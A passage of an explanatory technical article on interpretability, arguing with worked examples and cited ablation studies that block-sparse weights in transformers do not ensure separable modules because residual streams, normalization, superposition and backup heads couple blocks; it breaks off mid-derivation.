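# Why block-sparse weights do not guarantee separable modules in neural networks: coupling through residual streams, normalization, attention and gating

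## What are block-sparse weights, and when can two parts of a network be analysed separately?

A neural network turns its input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of weight matrices. Each entry in a weight matrix sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights are block-sparse when the units fall into groups, called blocks, with large weights inside each block and few or weak weights between blocks. If the rows and columns are ordered so that each block's units sit together, the matrix has dense squares along its diagonal and little or nothing elsewhere. Training sometimes produces this pattern on its own. Researchers can also encourage it by pruning (setting small weights to zero) or by adding a penalty for weights between blocks.

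Block-sparse weights interest interpretability researchers, who try to find out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. A large language model has billions of weights, too many for anyone to follow at once. If the model were divided into blocks, a researcher could work out each block in turn and combine the results. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the advantage of modular systems. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), which describes training models towards block structure, states that interpreting modules in isolation is feasible only if they interact very little, "i.e. if the clusterability is high". Clusterability here is a score computed from the weights.

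Most of the difficulty is in that "i.e.", because in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, one group of units can change what another group does even when no weight directly connects them.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. After any layer, the vector therefore equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The entries of the vector are its channels. A large model has thousands of them, and Mistral Large 2 has 12,288, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). One stream per token is the usual design, though the models trained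 in *cmHC* (2026) have four in parallel.

Layers come in two kinds, attention and MLP. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) multiplies the incoming vector h by a weight matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function σ to each of the resulting hidden units separately, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂ to get back to the size of the stream. Its output is W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are learned constants.

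Many modern language models instead use a gated MLP (*ViT-5*, 2026). Two matrices act on the same incoming vector, and the model multiplies the two results together, unit by unit, before applying the final matrix. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) gives the version in DeepSeek-R1 as SwiGLU(*a*, *b*) = SiLU(*a*) × *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two results and SiLU(*a*) is *a* multiplied by a smooth function of *a* that rises from 0 to 1.

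Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from every position it can access, which gives one score per position. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which produces positive weights that sum to one. These weights are called the attention pattern, and the head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors, one per position.

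Before a layer uses the residual stream, a normalization step rescales it. Two formulas are common:

LayerNorm: yᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + βᵢ

RMSNorm: yᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here x is the vector and i is the index of a channel. The mean and variance are taken over all channels, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesized that models do not need the subtraction of the mean and dropped it. Performance was comparable, and running time fell by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Most open-weight language models released since 2023 have done the same, and *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In both formulas the denominator, called the normalization scale, is a single number that depends on every channel.

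After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax over the logits gives the probability of each possible next token.

Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations for simplicity, reasoning that for a fixed input it does little more than multiply everything by one number. This simplification is reasonable for describing a single run of a model. It is riskier for studying what happens to one block when another changes, because the input to the normalization is then no longer fixed.

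### Cutting a weight graph into blocks

To look for blocks, researchers first turn the network into a graph. Filan and colleagues treat every neuron as a node and connect neurons in adjacent layers with edges whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The graph leaves out biases, the constants that a layer adds. They then divide the nodes into k groups, aiming to keep strong edges inside groups, and score the division by its normalized cut. For each group, this score divides the total strength of the edges that leave the group by the total strength of all edges attached to its members, counting an edge once for each end inside the group. The normalized cut is the sum of these ratios, and a low value means that little of each group's edge strength leaves the group. Finding the best division is computationally intractable for large graphs, so they approximate it with spectral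 clustering, which uses the graph's eigenvectors to place each neuron in a low-dimensional space and then groups nearby points.

Any matrix whose weights differ in size will show some clustering. Filan and colleagues therefore also shuffle the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and check whether the trained network splits into more clearly separated clusters than its shuffled copies do.

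Golechha and colleagues work with one weight matrix at a time and use a simpler score. They assign the rows and the columns of the matrix to blocks and compute

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in the same block) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs).

This clusterability is 1 when no weight crosses a block boundary. For k blocks of equal size, the value expected by chance is 1/k, because each block covers 1/k² of the matrix and there are k of them. With two blocks, a score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance.

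Take a 4 × 4 matrix with two blocks, each with two inputs and two outputs. Let the eight weights inside the blocks all equal 3 and the eight weights between blocks all equal 1. The squared weight inside the blocks is 72 out of 80, so C = 0.9, which is close to the value of 1 for full separation. However, a quarter of the absolute weight (8 out of 32) crosses between the blocks. Squaring the weights makes small connections contribute little to C, even where many of them together may have a considerable effect. The normalized cut of the same matrix is 0.5, compared with 1 for a matrix whose weights are all equal.

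A third score, Newman's modularity Q, comes from network science, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies it to neural networks. Q is the share of edge strength inside groups minus the share expected if edges were placed at random while each node kept its total strength. For the example matrix, Q is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the maximum for two equal groups is 0.5.

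The scores' differences matter less than their shared reliance on the weights alone. Filan and colleagues state that their definition leaves out the data and the network's activations, and C leaves them out too. Inserting a division or multiplication between two matrices therefore doesn't change C, although it may change the computation.

### Isolation, additivity and specialization

The word "modular" covers much more than clean separation between parts. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, find no agreed definition. They attribute this to the many properties the word is used for, including limited interaction between modules, functional specialization and reusability. Most authors use one or two of these. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, take a similar list from the philosophy of mind, in which a module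 responds only to specific kinds of input, has restricted access to outside information, and can be damaged without disrupting the other modules.

For the purpose of studying a network piece by piece, it helps to pull apart three claims about two blocks, A and B.

Isolation means that changing B leaves A's activity unchanged. A researcher's record of what A does on a given input therefore stays accurate whatever B does.

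Additivity holds when an output F, such as a logit, is the sum of a part that depends only on block A's state and a part that depends only on block B's. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) states the same condition for two groups of input variables, f(x) = g(x_U) + h(x_V). *Function Trees* (2024) points out that when a function is additive in a single variable, one can study that variable's effect independently of all the others, and the same benefit applies to blocks.

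The way to check is to change each block alone and then both together. Write a and b for the original states of the two blocks and a′ and b′ for altered ones. The mixed difference is

F(a′, b′) − F(a′, b) − F(a, b′) + F(a, b).

If F is a sum g(a) + h(b), every term in the mixed difference appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero. Conversely, if the mixed difference is zero for all values, holding a and b at a reference state and rearranging gives F(a′, b′) = F(a′, b) + [F(a, b′) − F(a, b)], which is a function of a′ plus a function of b′. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses the mixed difference, divided by the sizes of the two changes, to detect interactions between input features. A single non-zero value refutes additivity, but a single zero doesn't rule out interaction between the blocks at other values.

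Mixed differences in real models can be large. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured one in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where the model must complete a span of years with an end date later than the start date. Ablating a layer means replacing its output with something uninformative, here its average over a set of reference prompts. Ablating the MLP layer MLP1 lowered the logit difference, the model's margin in favour of correct answers, by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. If these effects were additive, ablating both layers would have lowered it by 0.891. It actually fell by 1.107, so the mixed difference is −0.216. Adding the two separate effects therefore underestimates the joint effect by about a fifth.

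Finally, specialization means that A and B do different tasks. The standard evidence for it is double dissociation, a concept from neuroscience in which damage to A impairs one function and spares another, while damage to B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) use this criterion in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, and warn against concluding that the computation as a whole is not modular because its neurons are unspecialized.

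Two parts of a network can be isolated and specialized without contributing additively to the output. Suppose A's activity a copies one input, B's activity b copies another, and the output is F = a × b. Isolation holds because neither activity depends on the other, and the blocks are specialized because each tracks its own input. But when a goes from 1 to 2 and b from 1 to 3, the mixed difference in F is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. Additivity would require it to be zero, so A's contribution to the output depends on the state of B.

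Two parts can also be additive without being isolated. Let b copy its input as before, but let a equal its own input plus b, with F = a + b. If a researcher sets a and b by hand, the mixed difference is always zero. But when the network runs normally, a changes whenever b changes, so raising b by one unit raises F by two. Parts can also be isolated and additive without being specialized, as when two identical units receive the same input and each supply half of the output.

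Structured weights also do not guarantee specialization in trained networks. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) report that a training penalty which concentrates weights inside preset groups does not give those groups meaningful roles in the task. They prefer to define modules by usage, meaning which inputs activate which units. For analysing parts of a network separately, specialization arguably matters less than whether a block is isolated and its effect is additive. A block with those properties is easy to study even if its role is redundant or uninteresting, while a highly specialized block is hard to study if its effect depends on many others.

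### Additivity depends on the output scale

Whether two blocks interact also depends on how one measures the output. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and F is the difference between their logits. Blocks A and B each add 2 to F when active, so on the logit scale the mixed difference is zero. The probability of the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−F)), and on that scale the result varies with the starting point:

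| F with neither block active | Probability with neither, one, both active | Mixed difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 |

The same two blocks appear to reinforce each other, act independently or interfere with each other, depending on the baseline. Only the baseline differs between the rows.

Statisticians in other fields know this problem well. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* expresses the interaction of two treatments both as the same four-term difference in response rates and as a ratio of odds, which corresponds to the logit scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, points out that two factors can be additive on a latent scale and still interact in the observed probabilities. According to *Choice of phenotype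 scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, any non-linear rescaling of an additive quantity creates interactions that can be detected with enough data.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling of the output that preserves order. For example, if A raises the output when B is off and lowers it when B is on, A's effect still reverses after such a rescaling. Such a reversal is a much more robust finding than a small mixed difference in probabilities.

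For language models, the difference between two logits is usually the safest choice. A token's log-probability equals its logit minus a term that combines the logits of the whole vocabulary, so blocks that contribute additively to every logit can still interact in log-probability. This term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one token's log-probability is subtracted from another's, leaving the difference between their logits.

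### Necessary and sufficient

Block-sparse weights are sufficient for separable modules if every network with such weights has separable modules, and necessary if every network with separable modules has such weights. One counterexample is enough to refute either claim, but it does not show how often the block pattern is a good guide to separability in practice.

Interpretability researchers use "necessary" and "sufficient" differently. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. An ablation can settle such a claim about one component and one behaviour, but not whether a property of weight matrices guarantees a property of the computation.

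We also can't expect a trained network to be exactly separable. A workable definition of a module is a part of a network that someone can understand, to a stated tolerance, without tracking the rest. For example, the tolerance might allow predictions that treat the blocks as if they did not interact to have an error of 0.1 in a logit difference, or to lose one percentage point of accuracy. Without a number like this, the claim that "the blocks barely interact" is hard to dispute or use.

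### A four-channel example

A very small network makes these definitions concrete. Its residual stream has four channels, r₁ to r₄. Channels 1 and 2 belong to block A, channels 3 and 4 to block B. A single MLP has one hidden unit per block:

- A's unit computes h_A = ReLU(r₁ + r₂) and adds the result to channel 1.
- B's unit computes h_B = ReLU(r₃ + r₄) and adds the result to channel 3.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. No weight connects the two blocks, so both MLP matrices have a clusterability of exactly 1, the maximum score. The output F is a logit equal to the sum of channels 1 and 3 after the MLP has added its output.

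Start with all four channels at 1. Then change A's channels to (2, 1), B's channels to (5, 3), and finally both:

| Channels of A | Channels of B | h_A | h_B | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | (5, 3) | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| (2, 1) | (5, 3) | 3 | 8 | 18 |

The large change in B does not affect h_A, so A is isolated from B, and B is likewise isolated from A. The mixed difference is 18 − 8 − 16 + 6 = 0. We cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the blocks are specialized, because both compute the same kind of sum and specialization depends on what their channels encode. So far the network has one layer and no normalization, attention or gate.

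## How does the shared residual stream connect blocks that look unconnected?

In the four-channel network, the two blocks stayed separate because no weight joined them. The same is true of much larger networks that meet a few conditions. Proving this is useful because each route by which one block affects another breaks one of those conditions.

### When block structure is sufficient

Divide the channels of the residual stream between two blocks, A and B, and divide the hidden units of every MLP between them too. (The argument is the same for more blocks.) Write x_A for A's channels. If W₁ has only zeros between the blocks, the input to A's hidden units is W₁ᴬx_A + b₁ᴬ, where W₁ᴬ is the part of W₁ that belongs to A. The nonlinearity σ acts on each hidden unit separately, so the activity of A's hidden units depends on x_A alone. If W₂ also has only zeros between the blocks, those units add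 their output to A's channels and to no others. After the layer, A's channels therefore equal

x_A + W₂ᴬ σ(W₁ᴬx_A + b₁ᴬ) + b₂ᴬ,

and x_B does not appear. The next layer starts from this vector and the same argument applies, so after any number of layers A's channels depend only on what they held at the start. If the embedding and the readout respect the blocks as well, the network is just two smaller networks running side by side. Deleting one would leave the other's output unchanged.

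The proof uses four conditions:

- All weights between blocks are exactly zero.
- Every matrix uses the same division of the channels.
- Every nonlinearity takes a single unit as its input.
- The embedding and the readout follow the blocks too.

No ordinary language model meets the condition on the embedding and readout, since every token's embedding fills the whole stream and every logit depends on all of it. Violating this condition matters least for analysis. With a dense embedding, both blocks receive the same token, but changing B's channels afterwards still doesn't change A's activity. With a dense linear readout, each logit is a number computed from A plus a number computed from B, as additivity requires. The logit F in the four-channel example is such a sum.

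Exact zeros matter more, especially in deep networks. The 4 × 4 matrix from the previous section, with weights of 3 inside the blocks and 1 between them, had a clusterability of 0.9. Applying it twice is the same as multiplying by its square, which has entries of 20 inside the blocks and 12 between them, and a clusterability of 0.74. Applying it three times gives entries of 144 and 112 and a clusterability of 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. A transformer mixes its channels more slowly than this if each layer adds only a small amount to the stream, but the leakage still builds up with depth.

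Normalization, attention and gating all make the condition about nonlinearities harder to meet, and the next three sections cover them. The condition that every matrix use the same blocks can fail even without them.

### Blocks that do not line up

Consider two matrices that act on the same four channels:

```
W₁ =  1 1 0 0        W₂ =  1 0 1 0
      1 1 0 0              0 1 0 1
      0 0 1 1              1 0 1 0
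      0 0 1 1              0 1 0 1
```

The blocks of W₁ are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and those of W₂ are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each matrix has a clusterability of 1 when scored with its own blocks, but the product W₂W₁ is a matrix of ones, with no block structure. W₁ spreads a signal that enters on channel 1 to channels 1 and 2. W₂ then spreads it from channel 1 to channels 1 and 3, and from channel 2 to channels 2 and 4.

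A researcher can detect this by applying the same division of the channels to every matrix. When W₂ is scored with the blocks of W₁, only four of its eight ones fall inside a block, so the clusterability of W₂ is 0.5, which is chance level. Scoring each matrix with the division that suits it best hides the problem.

Residual connections do not remove it. If two linear layers each add their output to the stream, the combined effect is

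(I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁,

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the original vector passing through unchanged. The terms W₁ and W₂ are what each layer adds in response to the original vector. The last term, W₂W₁, is the second layer's response to what the first layer added. In this example the top row of the total is (4, 2, 2, 1). The final 1 means that channel 4 affects channel 1, although neither matrix has a weight between them. The total still scores 0.8 with either set of blocks, because the large entries on the diagonal count heavily once squared.

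So far everything is linear, which means that isolation has failed but additivity has not: any logit that is a weighted sum of channels is still a part due to A plus a part due to B. One more nonlinear unit is enough to change that. Take the four-channel network again and add a second MLP with the blocks {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Its unit for {1, 3} computes h_C = ReLU(r₁ + r₃ − 12) and adds the result to channel 1. Its unit for {2, 4} computes ReLU(r₂ + r₄) and adds the result to channel 2, which has no effect on F. Both MLPs have perfect clusterability with their own blocks. Repeating the earlier test gives:

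| Channels of A | Channels of B | r₁ + r₃ after the first MLP | h_C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | (5, 3) | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| (2, 1) | (5, 3) | 18 | 6 | 24 |

The mixed difference was zero before and is now 24 − 8 − 20 + 6 = 2. The same change to A raises F by 2 when B is in its original state and by 4 when B is altered. Anyone who studied A with B held fixed would get an answer that is correct only for that state of B.

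### Virtual weights

Multiplying matrices from different layers is a general way to find connections between blocks that look unconnected. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix and "writes" to it by adding the output of another. Because layers only add to the stream between a write and a later read, the product of the earlier layer's write matrix and the later layer's read matrix gives the strength of the connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights.

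The virtual weight between two hidden units in different MLPs is the dot product of the earlier unit's write vector, which lists how much it adds to each channel, and the later unit's read vector, which lists how strongly each channel drives it. In the example above, A's first-layer unit has the write vector (1, 0, 0, 0), B's has (0, 0, 1, 0), and the second-layer unit C has the read vector (1, 0, 1, 0). Both dot products are 1, so C combines A and B with equal strength.

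Virtual weights can connect any two layers, because information stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it. A block found in one layer's matrices therefore has to be checked against every later layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with all the matrices attached to it, doesn't change the model's behaviour. Such a rotation can mix channels from different blocks, but it leaves the virtual weights between hidden units unchanged.

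Parts of a transformer can share the residual stream without interacting. An attention head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds or tens of thousands, so two heads can easily use separate directions. Elhage and colleagues tested how often heads interact in a small two-layer model made only of attention. They multiplied the matrices of each first-layer head by those of each second-layer head and compared the size of the product with the size expected from random matrices. Most heads showed no substantial connection. The main exception was one first-layer head that influenced where several second-layer heads attended. A software bug affected the published chart of these scores, but a separate test on the same model also found few connections of one type, in which a later head moves an earlier head's output. Removing those paths barely changed the model's performance.

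Elhage and colleagues expect more crowding in models with MLPs. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has channels. At that ratio, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many hidden units as the stream has channels. A stream with d channels has at most d directions at right angles to one another, so most of these units have to share directions for their outputs.

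### Overlap through superposition

Two components with entirely separate weights can still interact if a later component reads directions that both of them write. In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", usually as a direction in the stream. Overlap between components is hard to avoid when a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* calls superposition. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the features as lying along nearly orthogonal directions. Because the directions are not exactly orthogonal, a component that reads one feature can also pick up part of another feature written by a different component.

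Suppose five features share two dimensions, with directions spaced evenly around a circle. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, report that small trained networks sometimes learn this pentagon arrangement. The dot product between neighbouring directions is 0.31, so a unit that reads feature 1 also picks up 0.31 of each of features 2 and 5. If only one of these neighbours is active, a bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes the interference, because 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, so testing the neighbours one at a time would suggest that neither affects the unit. If both are active, the input is 0.62 and the unit outputs 0.31. The mixed difference for features 2 and 5 is therefore 0.31 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.31.

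Such collisions are rare for any given pair of features if features are rarely active. In one toy model that Olah and colleagues trained, each feature was active 2% of the time, so two particular features would both be active on one input in 2,500, assuming they are independent. But with 100 features in the model, at least two are active on about 60% of inputs, so some interference is common even if each particular case is rare.

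That toy model has to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and then recover each one. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, making 100 separate blocks, but 20 dimensions are too few for that. If every feature has a direction of length 1, the squared connections between different features must add up to at least 400, compared with 100 for the squared connections of features to themselves. Olah and colleagues call the unwanted connections interference weights. They also tried a harder version, in which the computation to be learned had eight separate blocks and 128 features had to pass through 16 dimensions. Here the interference weights overlapped in size with the useful ones, so ignoring all the small weights would not recover the original blocks. They describe the note as preliminary, but the lower bound of 400 follows from linear algebra rather than from their experiments.

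Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a real but very small language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalization so that the matrix products would be exact. They rewrote the model as direct connections between its input tokens, token positions, learned features and output logits. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, roughly 100 times the number of parameters.

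Many of these connections make no sense as part of a computation. For example, when the model has just processed the token "IN", as in the middle of ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest virtual weight from that token to the logits raises the logit for "utions". That continuation never occurs in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other paths outweigh it, and its effect on the output probabilities is about a thousandth that of the most important weights from the same token.

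To see how many virtual weights matter, Turner and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the output probabilities and removed the weakest. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the loss on the training corpus was 3.33 nats per token). Choosing which weights to remove by their size worked far worse. However, in a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped predictions on average, so a great many small connections are useful.

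Virtual weights alone do not show whether two blocks are separable. A zero virtual weight between two units rules out only one direct route between them. A large one shows that a route exists, but that route may have almost no effect on real text, because the two units are rarely active together or because other paths cancel the effect. Measuring how much one part affects another requires changing the first and observing the change in the second.

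### What happens when researchers remove a part

Ablation experiments on trained transformers show that later layers respond to changes in what earlier layers wrote. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that called for factual knowledge, such as which sport an athlete played. It measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer without passing through any later layer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the rest of the model can respond. The researchers ablated each layer by replacing its output with its outputs from other prompts.

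McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the correct answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the top answer, also reduced it less when an attention layer that increased it was ablated. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

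The direct effect of layer 23 (of 32) explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated for its removal. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs. The Chinchilla model showed this self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training and so favors networks with spare units. Dropout, which some researchers had suspected as the cause, therefore cannot be the only explanation.

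The same experiments also contain evidence that the coupling is limited. McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as "relatively loosely coupled" because ablating one attention layer changed only a few of the later ones. In their examples, one later attention layer compensated and the others contributed almost exactly what they had before. They caution that the compensating layer may have replaced missing features as well as the missing logit, which would have left the remaining layers with nothing to respond to. Even so, the pattern looks more like a few strong connections than widespread coupling, and a researcher could in principle find those connections and include them in an account of the block.

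GPT-2 small provides a well-studied example of these connections. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Earlier research had identified eight more heads as backups that become active when the name movers are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

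To check that the backups cause the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups are therefore not isolated, because their behaviour depends on the state of the name movers.

Their paper also gives a simple formula for how a backup can escape notice. Let q be 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is absent, and let a be the same for the backup. The output is

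F = q + (1 − q)a.

F is 1 with both present and stays at 1 if either one is removed alone, so both appear useless. Removing both lowers F to 0, and the mixed difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. In the intact model, the backup looks exactly like a component that never does anything. Gong and colleagues use this example to prove that no score based on a component's activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone can always distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing.

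Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much a component's ablation effect grows once the primary components are gone. With one primary component, the logit change the method uses is the mixed difference with its sign reversed. With several, it is the sum of all the interactions that link the candidate to them. Scoring the 141 heads other than the name movers with this method picked out the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 would be chance. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers in the intact model scored 0.93. However, ablating the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation matched the effect of ablating the known backups more closely than ablating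 the top eight from this ranking did.

The backups respond specifically to the removal of the name movers, not to disturbance in general. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did a similar amount of damage at a similar depth. Removing these sets identified the backups with an AUC of only 0.40.

Removing a head's output from the stream also changes the normalization scale, which can cause some self-repair by itself, but this rescaling did not create the backups. When Gong and colleagues repeated the ablations with the scale frozen at its original values, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effect. The AUC rose to 0.983 because the other heads' growth largely disappeared. With the scale fixed, later heads can respond only to changes in the stream's contents, which is the route that virtual weights describe.

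The method works less well as a general detector. Only four of its top eight heads were known backups. Across 12 further tests on other groups of heads, the score agreed with the measured amount of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. Such interactions seem to be widespread, but the precise results so far come mainly from one task in one small model.

None of the models in these experiments had block-sparse weights, so the results are not evidence of how strongly blocks would interact in a block-sparse model, but they show how a researcher could be misled. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem. A component can look important during an ablation because it gathers or amplifies what earlier components wrote, even if its own weights do not encode the ability in question, so a block's apparent role can come from another block.

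### Building the separation into the architecture

One response to coupling through a shared stream is to divide the stream. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream into two vectors. Attention layers add only to the token stream, and MLP layers add only to the context stream. The design also restricts how attention heads exchange information. In independent mixing, the strictest version, each head has its own slice of channels and the matrices have no weights between slices. In Kronecker mixing, a looser version, a single number controls how much of one head's slice passes to another. With six heads, this takes 36 numbers per matrix, compared with about 266,000 weights in a dense one.

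The models were small, with 29 million parameters according to the paper's abstract, and learned from grade-school teaching materials. All four versions in this comparison had two streams:

| Attention matrices | MLP matrices | Validation loss | Increase over dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

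Kerce and Fox recommend the Kronecker version because it raises the loss by only 2.5%. But its MLPs are still dense, so they let any head's channels affect any other's, and the blocks are not separate in the sense used here. Separating the MLPs accounts for more than half of the 7.9% increase. Splitting the stream also raises the loss, but the table doesn't show this because every row already has a split stream. In another experiment, with a larger vocabulary and less training, going from one stream to two raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or 3.5%.

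The two streams still affect each other. Each kind of layer writes to only one of them, but the MLPs take the sum of both as input, and the attention heads compute their queries and keys from the same sum. A change in the token stream therefore changes what the next MLP adds to the context stream. Kerce and Fox removed each stream in turn and found that the loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. They take this as confirmation that the streams have separate functions. The result shows that the model uses both streams, and uses the token stream more, but removing one at a time cannot show whether their effects are additive.

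The fully independent version separates the heads much more strongly. Each head's slice of channels, across both streams, forms one block. The attention value and output matrices and both MLP matrices use these same blocks, with exact zeros between them. Within the layers, this nearly meets the conditions for a set of parallel networks. The slices can still interact, but only through the attention pattern, because the queries and keys use dense matrices over the whole stream. In this small model, aligning the blocks in every matrix that carries content therefore brings a penalty of roughly 7.9%.

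Kerce and Fox also had to normalize each head's channels separately, because the shared scale of standard LayerNorm would have coupled the slices again at every layer.

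## How does normalization make each unit's input depend on all the others?

One normalization step is enough to couple the blocks in the four-channel network. The blocks are perfectly aligned and the weights between them are exactly zero, so neither problem from the previous section causes this coupling.

With an RMSNorm (γ = 1, ε = 0) in front of the MLP, the MLP's inputs are the normalized channels yᵢ = xᵢ/r, where r is the square root of the mean squared channel. The MLP still adds its output to the original stream, as in most transformers. When all four channels are 1, r is 1 and normalization changes nothing. If both of B's channels rise to 3, the mean square becomes (1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/4 = 5, so r is 2.24. A's normalized channels then fall from 1 to 0.447, even though A's own channels are still 1 and no weight connects them to B.

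| Channels of A | Channels of B | r | h_A | h_B | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | (1, 1) | 2.24 | 2.68 | 0.89 | 7.58 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 2.24 | 0.89 | 2.68 | 7.58 |
| (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The mixed difference is 10 − 7.58 − 7.58 + 6 = 0.84. Without normalization, the same changes would give zero. Isolation and additivity both fail here, even though the clusterability of both MLP matrices is still 1.

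### One shared number

All of this coupling passes through r. Normalization multiplies every channel of A by the same factor, so B can change the size of A's input but not its direction. B affects r only through the sum of its squared channels, so switching B from (3, 3) to (3, −3) would leave A's input unchanged.

A change in size alone can switch A's unit off if the unit has a negative bias. With no bias, the unit's output shrinks along with its input. But if the unit computes ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1), raising B from (1, 1) to (3, 3) takes its output from 1 to 0.

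To see how much each pair of channels contributes, start with the derivative of the scale itself, which Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, give as ∂r/∂xⱼ = xⱼ/(d r), where d is the number of channels. Applying the quotient rule to yᵢ = xᵢ/r gives

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = δᵢⱼ/r − xᵢxⱼ/(d r³) = (1/r)(δᵢⱼ − yᵢyⱼ/d),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The squares of the normalized channels average 1. If the channels are of similar size, one channel therefore has about 1/d as much effect on another as it has on itself. With the 12,288 channels of Mistral Large 2, that is less than 0.01%. Anyone who tested the channels two at a time would conclude that normalization hardly matters.

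The effect of a whole block is much larger, because the small terms add up. Scale block B by a factor 1 + e, so that each of its channels changes by e·xⱼ. Summing the derivative over B's channels, the change in A's channel i is

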